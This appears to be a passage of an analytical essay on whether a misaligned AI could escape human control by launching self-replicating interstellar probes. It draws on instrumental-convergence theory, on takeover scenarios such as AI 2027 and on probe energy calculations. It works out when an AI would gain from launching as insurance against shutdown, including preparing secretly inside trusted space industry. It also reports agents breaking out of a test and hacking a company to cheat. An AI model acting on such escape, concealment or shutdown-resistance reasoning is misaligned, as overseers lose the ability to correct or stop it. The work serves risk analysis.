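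| Risk in successive centuries | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, … | 6% | Practically zero | Zero |
| 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, … | 23% | 0.3% | Zero |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, the risk falls towards zero but too slowly to help. Stone's argument therefore holds if the total risk stays constant or falls slowly, but fails if it falls quickly enough. Expansion makes a quick fall harder. Because nothing travels faster than light, the number of settlements can grow at most with the cube of time. If it grew that fast, the risk from each settlement would have to fall faster than 1/*t*⁴ for the argument to fail.

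Even a civilisation that lasted for a limited time would need an extremely low risk if that risk stayed constant. A hundred billion systems that lasted a billion years would accumulate 10¹⁸ system-centuries. To have even a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, they would need a risk below about seven in 10¹⁹ per system per century. Ordinary law enforcement could hardly achieve that, but settlements that physically cannot build or launch a probe might. Ord suggests several such settlements, including robotic outposts that only gather energy and virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside.

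The calculation also treats the risks as known and independent, which Michael St. Jules questioned in another comment on Stone's essay. Suppose someone tosses a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and loses if it ever lands tails. A fair coin will eventually land tails but a two-headed coin never will, so the chance of losing cannot exceed the chance that the coin is fair, however many times it is tossed. Likewise, if probes cannot defeat a prepared civilisation, releasing a billion of them won't change that. Stone's 75% could mean that each release has a 75% chance of success, in which case repeated releases would make disaster almost certain. It could also mean 75% confidence that probes can win at all, in which case the chance that they end the civilisation never rises above 75%.

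Stone replied that a civilisation would need to be sure it had the two-headed coin, and could not easily tell that coin from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. This difficulty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make disaster inevitable.

If a rogue AI has already escaped, nobody needs to calculate the chance of a first release. The repeated events would then be the colony's attacks on its neighbours. These would be far from independent, because the same AI would be fighting similar defenders and both sides would learn from each attempt. If a hundred attacks failed because defence took far fewer resources than attack, the next hundred would probably fail too, unless the colony had since gained a large advantage in resources.

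## The cases that the loss would be small, recoverable or already sealed

If defence in space takes far fewer resources than attack, a rogue AI could keep its colony indefinitely, but everyone else could keep theirs too. Some people therefore accept that an escape might be permanent but deny that it would be a disaster.

### A universe divided among whoever arrives first

On this view, each party ends up holding the parts of space it reached first. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how such a division could last. If star systems go to whoever finds them first and are easy to defend, the groups with the most power when settlement begins could hold essentially all resources indefinitely. They might trade or give away some systems, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one.

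MacAskill treats this mainly as a danger, because if defence is easier than attack, a bad first division of territory could last for ever. It is less worrying if a rogue AI escaped with only one small probe, since it would start with almost nothing. But Forethought notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers learned to overcome them, so a permanent patchwork requires defence to still be easier once technology has stopped improving.

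The parties could also divide space by agreement. AI 2027, a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, has two endings. In the more hopeful one, an American superintelligence serves a committee of officials and company leaders, while its Chinese rival is misaligned but weaker. The United States gives the Chinese AI some of the resources of deep space in exchange for its cooperation. The scenario describes this ending as largely good for the world, even though a misaligned AI gets part of the universe.

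That piece could be large. A reader's comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario from early 2026 that changes some of AI 2027's assumptions, describes a treaty that limits one misaligned AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%. If both used their full allowance, a quarter would remain for everyone else. An AI whose last option is a single probe would probably have to accept less, because it would have far less power on Earth than those two.

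The harm from losing a share also depends on what the AI does with it. Forethought points out that anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long term must judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. A colony of conscious, contented machines might be worth something, which would make the loss smaller than the share, but a great deal of suffering in the colony could make the loss larger.

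### Locusts

In a July 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values are at a disadvantage in long-term competition. He began from what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that agents with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. For example, a utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way, and differ only in what they finally make with them. If the assumption holds, aligned settlers who start with nearly the whole solar system should end up with far more than an AI that starts with one probe.

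Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. His main example is agents with a "locust" value system, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn all of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even the paperclip-maker would not, because it needs the galaxy's matter for paperclips. On a flight to Andromeda at 0.5*c*, going 1% faster saves about 50,000 years. If whoever arrives first keeps everything, the locusts could take much more than the share they began with.

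Bargaining doesn't help with locusts either. Two parties who want to use the galaxy can both gain by agreeing not to waste it in a race, but locusts have no reason to agree because they want to burn it. Carlsmith adds that if defence isn't much easier than attack, the locusts' neighbours would also have to keep up with them in an arms race.

An escaped AI with some use for matter and energy would be more like the paperclip-maker than a locust. Carlsmith conceded that he had picked locusts because they make the assumption fail, and that real competition might never produce them. But he also suggested that competition favours agents who come to value growth for its own sake. Good values might bring other handicaps, such as a refusal to lie or the need to protect fragile human bodies, and a rogue AI could benefit from these without being a locust. Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would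 probably require limits on competition, although the amount of control this might involve frightened him.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that Carlsmith had overestimated the damage. In a comment on the talk, Greenblatt put the chance that space conflict is defence-dominant at perhaps 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts completely unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The calculation behind this is

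expected loss = 0.8 × (loss if defence dominates) + 0.2 × (loss if it does not)

The expected loss is 20% of all resources if locusts take almost nothing where defence dominates and almost everything where it doesn't. If they took a tenth even where defence dominates, the expected loss would be 28%.

The argument for defence in that discussion is that everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly. Whoever arrives first can therefore use a small part of their resources on protection and force an attacker to use far more. One counterargument is that the most efficient large structures might be unable to dodge incoming weapons, so a defender would have to use less efficient ones, a drawback that is easy to overlook. Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident that space warfare is defence-dominant, and that their confidence surprised him.

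Greenblatt's 20% is an estimate for unchecked competition in general, so it doesn't apply to a single escape. If defence is easier than attack, the AI keeps its colony, and the loss depends on how much it reaches before others do. If attack is easier, the danger is serious when many strong parties are competing, but a civilisation pursuing one weak fugitive could benefit, because it may be able to destroy the fugitive's colony while the colony is small.

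Greenblatt named two other problems that he considered about as serious as locusts. The first is vacuum decay, which might let a party with very few resources destroy everything. If that is possible, the size of the AI's share hardly matters. The second is a race to launch probes, which could put people who want to stop and think at a disadvantage.

### Whether a larger expansion could contain the escaped AI

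A more active answer is that aligned settlers could surround the colony or overtake its descendants. Replying to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, the forum user Sharmake argued that once a civilisation has started building even one Dyson swarm, almost nothing could wipe it out unless our understanding of physics is badly wrong. Jordan Stone conceded that each galactic threat, including probes, could probably be dismissed on its own, but answered that at least one or two of them were likely to be possible.

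The escaped AI has a head start, but it would need decades to reach another star and build up industry there. At 0.1*c*, its probe would take 42.5 years to reach the nearest star. If the colony then grew as fast as in Armstrong and Sandberg's model of dismantling Mercury, it would need another 31 years to build large-scale industry. Those left at home would have more than 70 years to prepare, or about 40 if the probe travelled at 0.5*c*. They would also start with working factories and the Sun's energy. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. If aligned settlers could capture that much energy in time, they could claim most of what is within reach before the colony could launch on a similar scale.

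This would contain the colony without removing it. With strong defences, aligned settlers who reached the surrounding stars first could hold them against the AI. Removing the colony would mean attacking a defended star, a problem Beren Millidge has analysed for whole galaxies at war.

Containment requires somebody to expand into space, and they might choose not to. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* suggests that friendly AI may well stay at home if it follows the intentions of companies, militaries or governments. The people in charge might oppose space colonisation, or it might fall outside their organisation's mandate. Stone's proposal to ban interstellar travel until a system of governance exists would also leave other stars open to any probe that had already left. News of an escape might change people's minds quickly, but if nobody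 noticed the launch, the AI's head start would keep growing.

In another discussion, Sharmake accepted that people would lose to an escaped misaligned AI unless they had an aligned one with somewhat similar capabilities.

### Whether the launch would change anything

The most dismissive objection is that a launch would make no difference. An AI able to build a self-replicating probe would already have defeated humanity, so the future would be lost whether or not it launched one, while an AI that couldn't defeat humanity would be caught and shut down long before it could build one.

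In the darker ending of AI 2027, the AI persuades people to build large numbers of robots, then kills all humans with a biological weapon. It sends out von Neumann probes only after further industrialising, when there are no humans left to escape from.

The struggle on Earth may also end before anyone could launch. Sharmake expects AI progress to be so fast that rogue spacefarers would have very little time to get out of control. Forethought argues that when AI is rapidly improving itself, even a small lead could soon become decisive. If so, a stalemate would be unlikely to last long enough for anyone to build a secret space industry.

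The objection is right that a launch adds to the loss mainly when the AI gets a probe away and is then defeated on Earth. The extra expected loss is

(chance that a probe escapes and the AI loses on Earth) × (loss caused by its colony)

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 10% chance of taking over Earth and a 1% chance of failing to do so but launching a probe first. Even if we lost everything to the probe's colony, the chance of escape would raise the expected loss only from 10% to 11%. Preventing a takeover would then matter far more than preventing an escape. If both chances were 10%, the two would matter equally.

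But an AI might be strong enough to launch a probe and still too weak to win on Earth. It can escape with a single spacecraft, but to win it has to overcome every government and rival AI that could stop it. An AI that outperforms human engineers could still lose to a stronger AI. In the hopeful ending of AI 2027, the Chinese system is already superintelligent, but it accepts a deal because its American rival is more capable and has more computing power. An AI in that position might be able to build a probe, and if it expected to lose, it would have a strong reason to send one.

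*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* tells a fictional story about another AI that has neither won nor been defeated. Expecting its makers to discover its misalignment, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with a rival AI. The US government later orders its shutdown, but it has already copied itself secretly to computers around the world, where it considers whether to seize power or offer humans a deal. This AI hides on Earth, not in space, but an AI that prepares for defeat in this way would have good reason to consider a probe as another backup.

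Preparing a probe would be much harder than copying software. An AI that was already being hunted would probably have too little time to build its own mines and factories. It would have a better chance if people had already automated industry in space and trusted it to run that industry, because it could then prepare before anyone suspected it. The case in which an AI launches a probe and then loses on Earth is therefore fairly narrow today, but it would become more likely as space industry grew.

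A launch could matter even after an AI had defeated humanity. Forethought estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If the AI killed all humans and later broke down, such a species might still have a large future in space, but probes the AI had already sent could take much of it.

### Where each view departs from the case for permanent loss

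Each view rejects at least one of the five premises in the case for permanent loss, or rejects that case's unstated assumption that things would be better without the launch.

| View | What it rejects | What would have to be true | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork: each party keeps what it reaches first | Premise 5: the colony would take or endanger a large part of the future | Defence stays much easier than attack, or the parties keep to an agreement | The AI's share could be large, or it could cause vacuum decay |
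| Containment: a larger aligned expansion surrounds or overtakes the AI | Premise 5, and sometimes premise 3 (nobody could stop or catch the probe) or 4 (nobody could remove the colony) | Aligned settlers launch soon enough and in much greater numbers | They may not want to expand, or may not notice the escape |
| Already sealed, because the AI has won | The unstated assumption | Any AI able to build a probe can also defeat humanity and every rival AI | A weaker AI may launch a probe before it loses |
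| Already sealed, because people stop the AI early | Premise 3 | Someone detects the AI before it controls enough industry | It may prepare inside a space industry that people trust |

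## Whether an AI would want to send probes to other stars

The case for permanent loss assumes that a capable AI would want to send probes. Nobody can examine the wishes of a system that doesn't exist yet, so writers on the subject ask what would be useful to it. An agent can pursue most goals better if it survives and has plenty of matter and energy, and other stars offer more of both, as well as a refuge.

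### Why many goals favour survival and resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win games once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to take money and computing power, which would improve its play. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He also extended the reasoning to space. Damage is usually local, so a system gains by spreading out its copies. Most resources lie beyond Earth, so it gains by exploring and by reaching each region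 before anyone else.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that agents with very different final goals (things they want for their own sake) will share some instrumental goals (things they want as a means). Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis and applied it to self-replicating probes. An AI that can build them can settle much of the universe with only one successful launch, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the AI had little use for the extra resources. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant stars to power computers that worked out better ways to run the planet, or to build stronger defences around it.

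Bostrom was describing an AI with no serious rivals, and he warned that other powerful agents would complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understood. A rogue AI that needs to escape has rivals, so although it would benefit just as much from how few resources a single probe requires, it could not take its time building one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modeled the thesis mathematically. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a stock of resources, which determines what it can do in each region. Suppose the agent can get more resources from a region than it uses up there, and these would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. They prove that every optimal plan then includes taking those resources, even if the agent doesn't care what happens in that region. They give space travel as an example, since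 an agent that uses some of its resources to reach a new region can then use whatever it finds there.

The agent in this model always finds the best plan, and it cares only about the final state of the universe, so a delay of a million years doesn't matter to it. No one is hunting for it either. An AI deciding whether to launch a probe from a solar system full of opponents would have to consider both time and danger.

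### What a launch is worth to three kinds of AI

An AI's goal would determine whether it should give up its only star system for a one in a thousand chance of holding the whole Milky Way, with its 250 billion stars.

If the AI wants as much of something as possible, and the amount it can make is proportional to its resources, a one-in-1,000 chance of gaining the galaxy's 250 billion star systems is worth 250 million star systems to it. It would accept the gamble even if the chance were one in 100 billion. If it wants only a fixed amount that one star system can supply, the rest of the galaxy adds nothing, and the gamble is worth a thousandth of what it already has.

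A third AI also wants as much as possible but is impatient, and values anything 3% less for each year it has to wait. Suppose its colonies spread outwards at a fraction *v* of light speed through space with *n* stars per cubic light year, and *r* is its yearly discount rate. If they never stop to build, the present value of all the stars they reach, measured in star systems held today, is

8π*nv*³/*r*³

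With a speed of 0.5*c* and four stars per thousand cubic light years, roughly the density near the Sun, this comes to about 445 star systems. Almost all of that value comes from stars reached in the first 300 years, so the rest of the galaxy adds very little. The one in a thousand chance is therefore worth less than half a star system.

| What the AI wants | Value of the star system it holds | Value of a one in a thousand chance of the galaxy | Would it trade? |
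|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 1 | 250 million | Yes |
| A fixed amount that one star system can supply | 1 | 0.001 | No |
| As much as possible, but worth 3% less for each year of delay | 1 | About 0.4 | No |

The third answer depends heavily on the discount rate. At 0.3% a year, the stars would be worth about a thousand times as much, and the AI would accept. All three answers assume that the AI maximises expected value. Many people would refuse to stake everything on a one in a thousand chance, however large the prize, and an AI might refuse too.

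In practice, a launch would rarely cost an AI everything it had, and an AI that people are trying to shut down doesn't securely hold anything. For such an AI, a probe is a form of insurance. Let *q* be its chance of surviving at home if it doesn't launch, *d* the amount by which launching lowers that chance, and *s* the chance that the probe founds a lasting colony. An AI with a bounded goal that it could pursue equally well in either place should launch if

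*s*(1 − *q* + *d*) > *d*

The left side is the chance that the AI loses at home but its colony survives. The right side is the chance of survival at home that the AI gives up by launching. If the AI has a 50% chance of surviving at home and the probe has a 10% chance of success, the AI should accept a fall in its chance of surviving at home to about 44.5%. If the probe has only a 0.1% chance, the AI should accept a fall of no more than about 0.05 percentage points. An AI that is certain to lose at home should launch however small the probe's chance of success.

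An AI with a bounded goal may have reason to launch probes if the goal requires keeping something going, such as a computation or an archive. It has much less reason if it can finish the goal. Bostrom argues that even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might gather resources without limit, because it could always check once more that it had made them correctly. But each check is less useful than the last, and he assumes that gathering the extra resources has no downside for the AI. If a launch might lead to the AI's discovery, that risk would far outweigh the benefit of another check.

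Insurance is also less attractive to an impatient AI. Even at 0.5*c*, the first big return from the nearest star would take about 40 years. At a 3% discount rate, a star system gained after that delay is worth about 30% of one held today. If the probe has a one in a thousand chance of success, the AI should still launch it if everything it gives up, including safety at home, is worth less than 0.03% of a star system held today. But an AI that halved the value of everything for each year of delay would value the same colony at less than a trillionth of a star system. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* gives an everyday example of impatience. An AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

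Bostrom points out that discounting the future need not stop an expansion once it is under way, because the AI discounts the resources a future probe will use as much as the gain from it. The first launch is harder to justify, since the AI uses resources now and gets nothing back for decades.

### What the AI would risk by launching

The biggest drawback of building a probe might be the risk of getting caught. An AI that people still trust could lose that trust if someone noticed it diverting materials to a spacecraft, so a probe meant as a precaution against defeat could lead to that defeat. This risk matters less as the AI's position worsens, because an AI that people are already hunting has little secrecy left to lose. But by then it might be too late to build a probe, so the best plan might be to prepare in secret and launch only if defeat looked likely.

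Instead of building probes, the AI could use the same equipment and effort to hide more copies of itself on Earth, strengthen its defences or improve its position in negotiations. Bostrom lists several reasons why even an AI with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped, including the resources required, a conflict with its values and a binding promise. A promise could matter a great deal to a weaker AI. If it had accepted a share of space in return for peace, it could lose the whole deal by secretly launching a probe.

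The probe also couldn't help much in a struggle on Earth. At 0.5*c*, the AI would wait nearly 13 years for confirmation that the probe had reached the nearest star, and at 0.1*c* nearly 47 years. A conflict between advanced AI systems might be over within months. The launch would therefore appeal mainly to an AI that valued what the colony would do after the AI's defeat. An AI that cared only about its own survival, and didn't count a copy as itself, would gain very little. Bostrom thinks software agents may care less about the survival of any particular copy than about the survival of their goals, since they can easily copy themselves or move to new hardware.

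### Copies that could become rivals

Omohundro notes that an AI with many copies would usually still want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies'. Distance increases this uncertainty, because a colony has to adapt to a place its sender has never seen, and if it begins to pursue other goals, the sender will only find out years later.

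Competition between colonies could also favour the disloyal ones. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) argues that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how frontier settlers behave, including how many "seeds" they launch and how fast these fly. The colonies that win might resemble Carlsmith's locusts more than the AI that sent them.

In a later essay, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson suggested that a strong world government might ban interstellar settlement because independent colonies could drift in their values and compete with industries at home. A single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could also undo the government's success everywhere else. Hanson was writing about governments, but an AI that ruled the solar system might also prefer to keep everything within reach.

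By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue them for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. Error-correcting codes can protect a written description of a goal, but it is harder to ensure that a mind that keeps learning for thousands of years will always interpret that description the same way. Current AI systems don't have a separate file of goals to protect, because whatever they aim at is mixed in with everything else they have learned.

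Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes a way to control colonies without waiting for messages from home. Each probe would carry an AI that remained more powerful than anyone else in the colony, enforced a short list of rules and let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. The proposal is meant for a peaceful civilisation, but a rogue AI could use the same design to keep its colonies loyal. It might find this easier, because it wouldn't need anyone's agreement on the rules. It would have difficulty choosing the probes' AIs, because varying their designs to avoid a shared flaw would make it more likely that at least one was faulty.

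The risk of drift should deter an AI that is secure at home much more than one that is about to lose. The secure AI could end up facing a rival with the resources of other stars. For an AI facing destruction, a colony that kept only some of its goals might be better than nothing. Omohundro similarly expects defeated AI systems to accept changes that preserve some of their goals if the alternative is destruction. Even for an AI with an unbounded goal and plenty to lose, drift would have to be very likely or very harmful to outweigh the potential gain. If only one colony in a hundred stayed loyal and the others did no harm, the gamble in the table would still be worth 2.5 million star systems.

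### Whether an AI would do whatever is useful

These calculations assume that an AI would do whatever helped it achieve its main goal. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that people who argue that AI is dangerous assume this too quickly. Power would help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents would pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

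Gallow tests the thesis by asking what an AI would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random from all possible desires. He finds that it would tend to keep its existing desires, leave less to chance and have more choices later, but he finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. The last two tendencies conflict when an AI considers launching a probe, since a probe could give it many more choices but would leave a great deal to chance. Training doesn't produce desires at random, however, so Gallow's result is only a starting point for predicting what a real AI would want.

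Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves between states of the world, receives a reward for each one, and can never leave the shutdown state. They prove that, among all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, at least as many favour an option with more future states as favour shutdown. The same counting seems to support launching a probe, because a second star system gives the AI more possible futures. Thorstad replies with an imaginary "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Either engineers could make a dangerous AI safe by offering it Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or counting arrangements is a poor way to predict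 what an AI will do.

Thorstad is also hopeful about language models' moral understanding. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave good moral reasons. This is encouraging, but an AI that recognises in conversation that an action is wrong might still take it while working on a task.

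The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test, roamed the internet for days and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on the test. It also reports that Anthropic found its own models had broken into three outside organisations. These incidents show that current agents sometimes gain access without permission when it helps with a task. They don't show that the agents wanted to survive or gather resources for a longer-term purpose, as an AI that sent a probe to another star probably would.

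Thorstad's objection applies more strongly to a violent takeover than to a launch. An AI that refused to harm people might still see nothing wrong in sending a small probe to an uninhabited star. A colony that kept the same scruples would presumably also be less dangerous. The objection casts doubt on how likely anyone is to build an AI with a patient, unbounded goal and few competing values, but it is consistent with the claim that such an AI would have a strong reason to launch.

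### Leaving quietly

An AI that wanted to leave might not want to fill the galaxy. As Ivliev reports, Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations which let AI help make their decisions may lose interest in galactic expansion, if prestige and romance are its main motives. Ivliev agrees that a rational AI might see no point in an empire, but thinks that it would still want backups. He gives the condition as

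*pV* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilisation confined to one place, *V* is the value it places on surviving and preserving its knowledge, and *c* is the share of its energy budget needed to send backups (not the speed of light). Ivliev considers this share so small that even a low risk of catastrophe would justify sending them.

The condition assumes that the backups work and that sending them is safe. A rogue AI couldn't count on either, and the probe would use a much larger share of its resources than of a civilisation's. But it might face a high chance of destruction within a year, whereas Ivliev's civilisation worries about the next billion years. The stronger its enemies, the more a backup is worth to it, as long as they don't discover the launch.

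Ivliev expects small probes that hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and use only a little of each system's resources. In his example, a civilisation launches about one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe produces two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. This expansion would be less conspicuous than building Dyson swarms but would still reach a great many stars.

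One objection is that an advanced AI might prefer to use all its resources for computing at home. Ivliev answers that computing concentrated in one place remains vulnerable, so even an AI that used most of its resources there could set aside a tiny fraction for backups.

A rogue AI would have another reason to stay quiet, since a small probe and a dim colony would be harder to find. An AI that wanted only a backup might stay quiet indefinitely and leave most of the galaxy to others. An AI with an unbounded goal would lose too much by leaving stars unused, so it would stay quiet only until it was strong enough to expand openly. Their colonies could look the same from Earth at first, so people could not safely assume that a small colony would stay small.

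## What an interstellar launch would cost and how fast a probe could go

A probe to another star needs energy to accelerate, and usually much more to carry whatever it will use to stop. Published designs differ so much in mass, speed and braking system that a single launch could take anywhere from ten seconds to thousands of years of the world's electricity output. The best-known calculation is in Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in six hours". The project it describes is far larger than an escape, but an escaping AI would face most of the same engineering problems.

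### How the six-hour calculation works

Armstrong and Sandberg asked what it would take to send a self-replicating probe to every galaxy within reach. They used exploratory engineering, which means designing things that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything in nature and automate any task humans can do.

The project begins by dismantling Mercury over 31 years to build a Dyson swarm. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they receive into useful energy, and a tenth of this energy lifts material off the planet. Turning that material into new collectors in orbit takes five years. On these figures, one square metre of collectors gathers enough energy in five years to lift the material for nearly 700 more square metres. The first square kilometre would grow into a full swarm in about six of these five-year rounds.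 If processing took 50 years instead of five, building the swarm would take about two centuries by the same arithmetic.

Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. In three designs, most of the remaining mass is a rocket for braking. A fission rocket can slow the probe from 0.5*c*, a fusion rocket from 0.8*c* and an antimatter rocket from 0.99*c*. A fourth design has no braking rocket and travels to the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of space removes most of its speed relative to its surroundings on the way. This wouldn't help a probe going to a nearby star, because space doesn't expand noticeably over such a short distance.

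A coilgun, rather than a rocket, gets each probe up to speed. It is a long row of electromagnetic coils that switch on in turn and pull the probe along without touching it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the electricity becomes the probe's kinetic energy.

They also allow for collisions with dust. Their probe has no shield, but it folds into a cross-section of one square centimetre and can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade blast, which is what a grain of about a billionth of a gram would deliver at 0.99*c*. They calculate that about one probe in 31 would reach the most distant galaxies at this speed, so they plan to send 40 to each galaxy. Their formula leaves a 27% chance of losing all 40 on the longest flights, although they write that this number guarantees an arrival. Nearer galaxies would be much safer targets, and at the two lower speeds two probes per galaxy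 are enough.

| Cruising speed | Braking rocket | Launch mass with a 30-gram payload | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Sun's output needed, 30-gram payload | Sun's output needed, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 0.8c | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 0.99c | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
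| 0.99c | None | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title are the time the Sun takes to give off enough energy for all 1.5 billion launches in the fusion design, assuming the swarm is already built and powers nothing else. The figure includes losses in the collectors and the launcher, but not the time needed to build the swarm, the launchers or the probes. Nobody would try to launch them all in six hours, since that would mean firing 70,000 probes a second. In MIRI's interview, Sandberg says that it would hardly matter if the launches took 15 years.

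Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable part of the design. In the interview, Sandberg also names payload size. With a 500-tonne payload, a fusion engine 45% less efficient than they assumed would increase the time needed for the launches from 11,400 years to a billion years.

### Energy for a single probe

An escape needs only one probe to reach one star. The kinetic energy of a probe of mass *m* moving at speed *v* is

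*E* = (*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

The factor *γ* is about 1.005 at 0.1*c*, 1.155 at 0.5*c* and 7.09 at 0.99*c*. Accelerating each kilogram therefore takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules to reach 0.1*c*, 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules to reach 0.5*c* and 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules to reach 0.99*c*, not counting losses in the launcher. Reaching 0.5*c* takes about 31 times as much energy as reaching 0.1*c*.

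A one-tonne probe travelling at 0.5*c* has about 3,900 terawatt-hours of kinetic energy. The world generates a little over 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so this is about six and a half weeks of the world's output. At 0.1*c*, the same probe has 126 terawatt-hours, or about a day and a half of output.

With Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, 1,000 square kilometres of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would take about three weeks to gather enough energy to launch one tonne at 0.1*c*, or about two years for 0.5*c*, so an AI wouldn't need a Dyson swarm. That collector area is far larger than anything built in space so far, but a self-copying factory could build it long before it had taken a planet apart.

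Delivering the energy quickly enough is harder. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026), a proposal for a swarm of tiny probes, assumes a launch at 10,000 times Earth's gravity. To bring a probe to 0.1*c* at that acceleration, a coilgun would have to be 4.6 million kilometres long, about 12 times the distance to the Moon. Reaching 0.5*c* would take a gun about 140 million kilometres long, nearly the distance from Earth to the Sun. A one-tonne probe would reach 0.1*c* in about five minutes, absorbing on average more than 400 times the average output of all the world's power stations. Gentler acceleration would need less power but a longer gun. Sandberg describes launchers of this kind as "feasible but cumbersome" and thinks lasers deserve more study.

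### Why stopping is harder than starting

A launcher can stay at home, but the first probe to reach a star finds no equipment there to slow it down. If it brakes with a rocket, it has to carry the fuel for the whole flight, and the launcher has to accelerate that fuel as well. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass the probe must have before braking, *m*₀, for a given mass afterwards, *m*₁:

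*m*₀/*m*₁ = [(1 + *β*)/(1 − *β*)]^(*c*/2*u*)

Here *β* is the speed the probe has to lose, as a fraction of light speed, and *u* is the speed of the rocket's exhaust. If the exhaust leaves at 0.1*c* and the probe has to lose 0.5*c*, the ratio is 3⁵, or 243. The launcher must then accelerate 243 tonnes for each tonne that stops at the destination. That takes about 30 years of the world's electricity, compared with six and a half weeks' worth to launch one tonne with no means of stopping. At a cruising speed of 0.1*c*, the ratio is 2.7 and the launch takes about four days' worth of electricity.

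If a probe has to launch itself as well as stop, its ratio of fuelled to empty mass must be the square of the ratio needed for stopping alone (Bailer-Jones, 2026, *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*). With exhaust at 0.1*c*, the squared ratio is about 7 at a cruising speed of 0.1*c* and 59,000 at 0.5*c*. The payload in Freitas's design weighs 1,000 tonnes, including the 443-tonne seed factory. Stopping it from 12% of light speed takes a craft of about 107,000 tonnes, and getting that craft up to speed takes a fully fuelled ship of 10.7 million tonnes. Nearly all of that mass is deuterium and helium-3, which the ship's builders would have to mine from the atmosphere of a giant planet.

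An exhaust speed of 0.1*c* is optimistic. Freitas based his ship on Daedalus, a fusion rocket designed in the 1970s by the British Interplanetary Society, with an exhaust speed of 0.033*c*. At that exhaust speed, slowing down from 0.1*c* takes a mass ratio of about 21, while slowing down from 0.5*c* takes about 17 million. An AI with fusion rockets would therefore have a strong reason to send its probes at around 0.1*c*, even if it could launch them much faster.

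Armstrong and Sandberg's fission design is even more doubtful. They assume an exhaust speed of about 0.04*c*, and concede that fission may be the least conservative part of their paper. Bailer-Jones describes a detailed fission rocket design with an exhaust speed of 0.017*c*. At that speed, stopping 30 grams from 0.5*c* would take about three billion tonnes instead of 35 tonnes. Fission also requires a minimum mass of fuel to sustain a chain reaction, but their rocket consumes itself until only the 30-gram payload remains. If the engine failed when the craft had shrunk to a kilogram, the probe would still be moving at about 0.14*c*.

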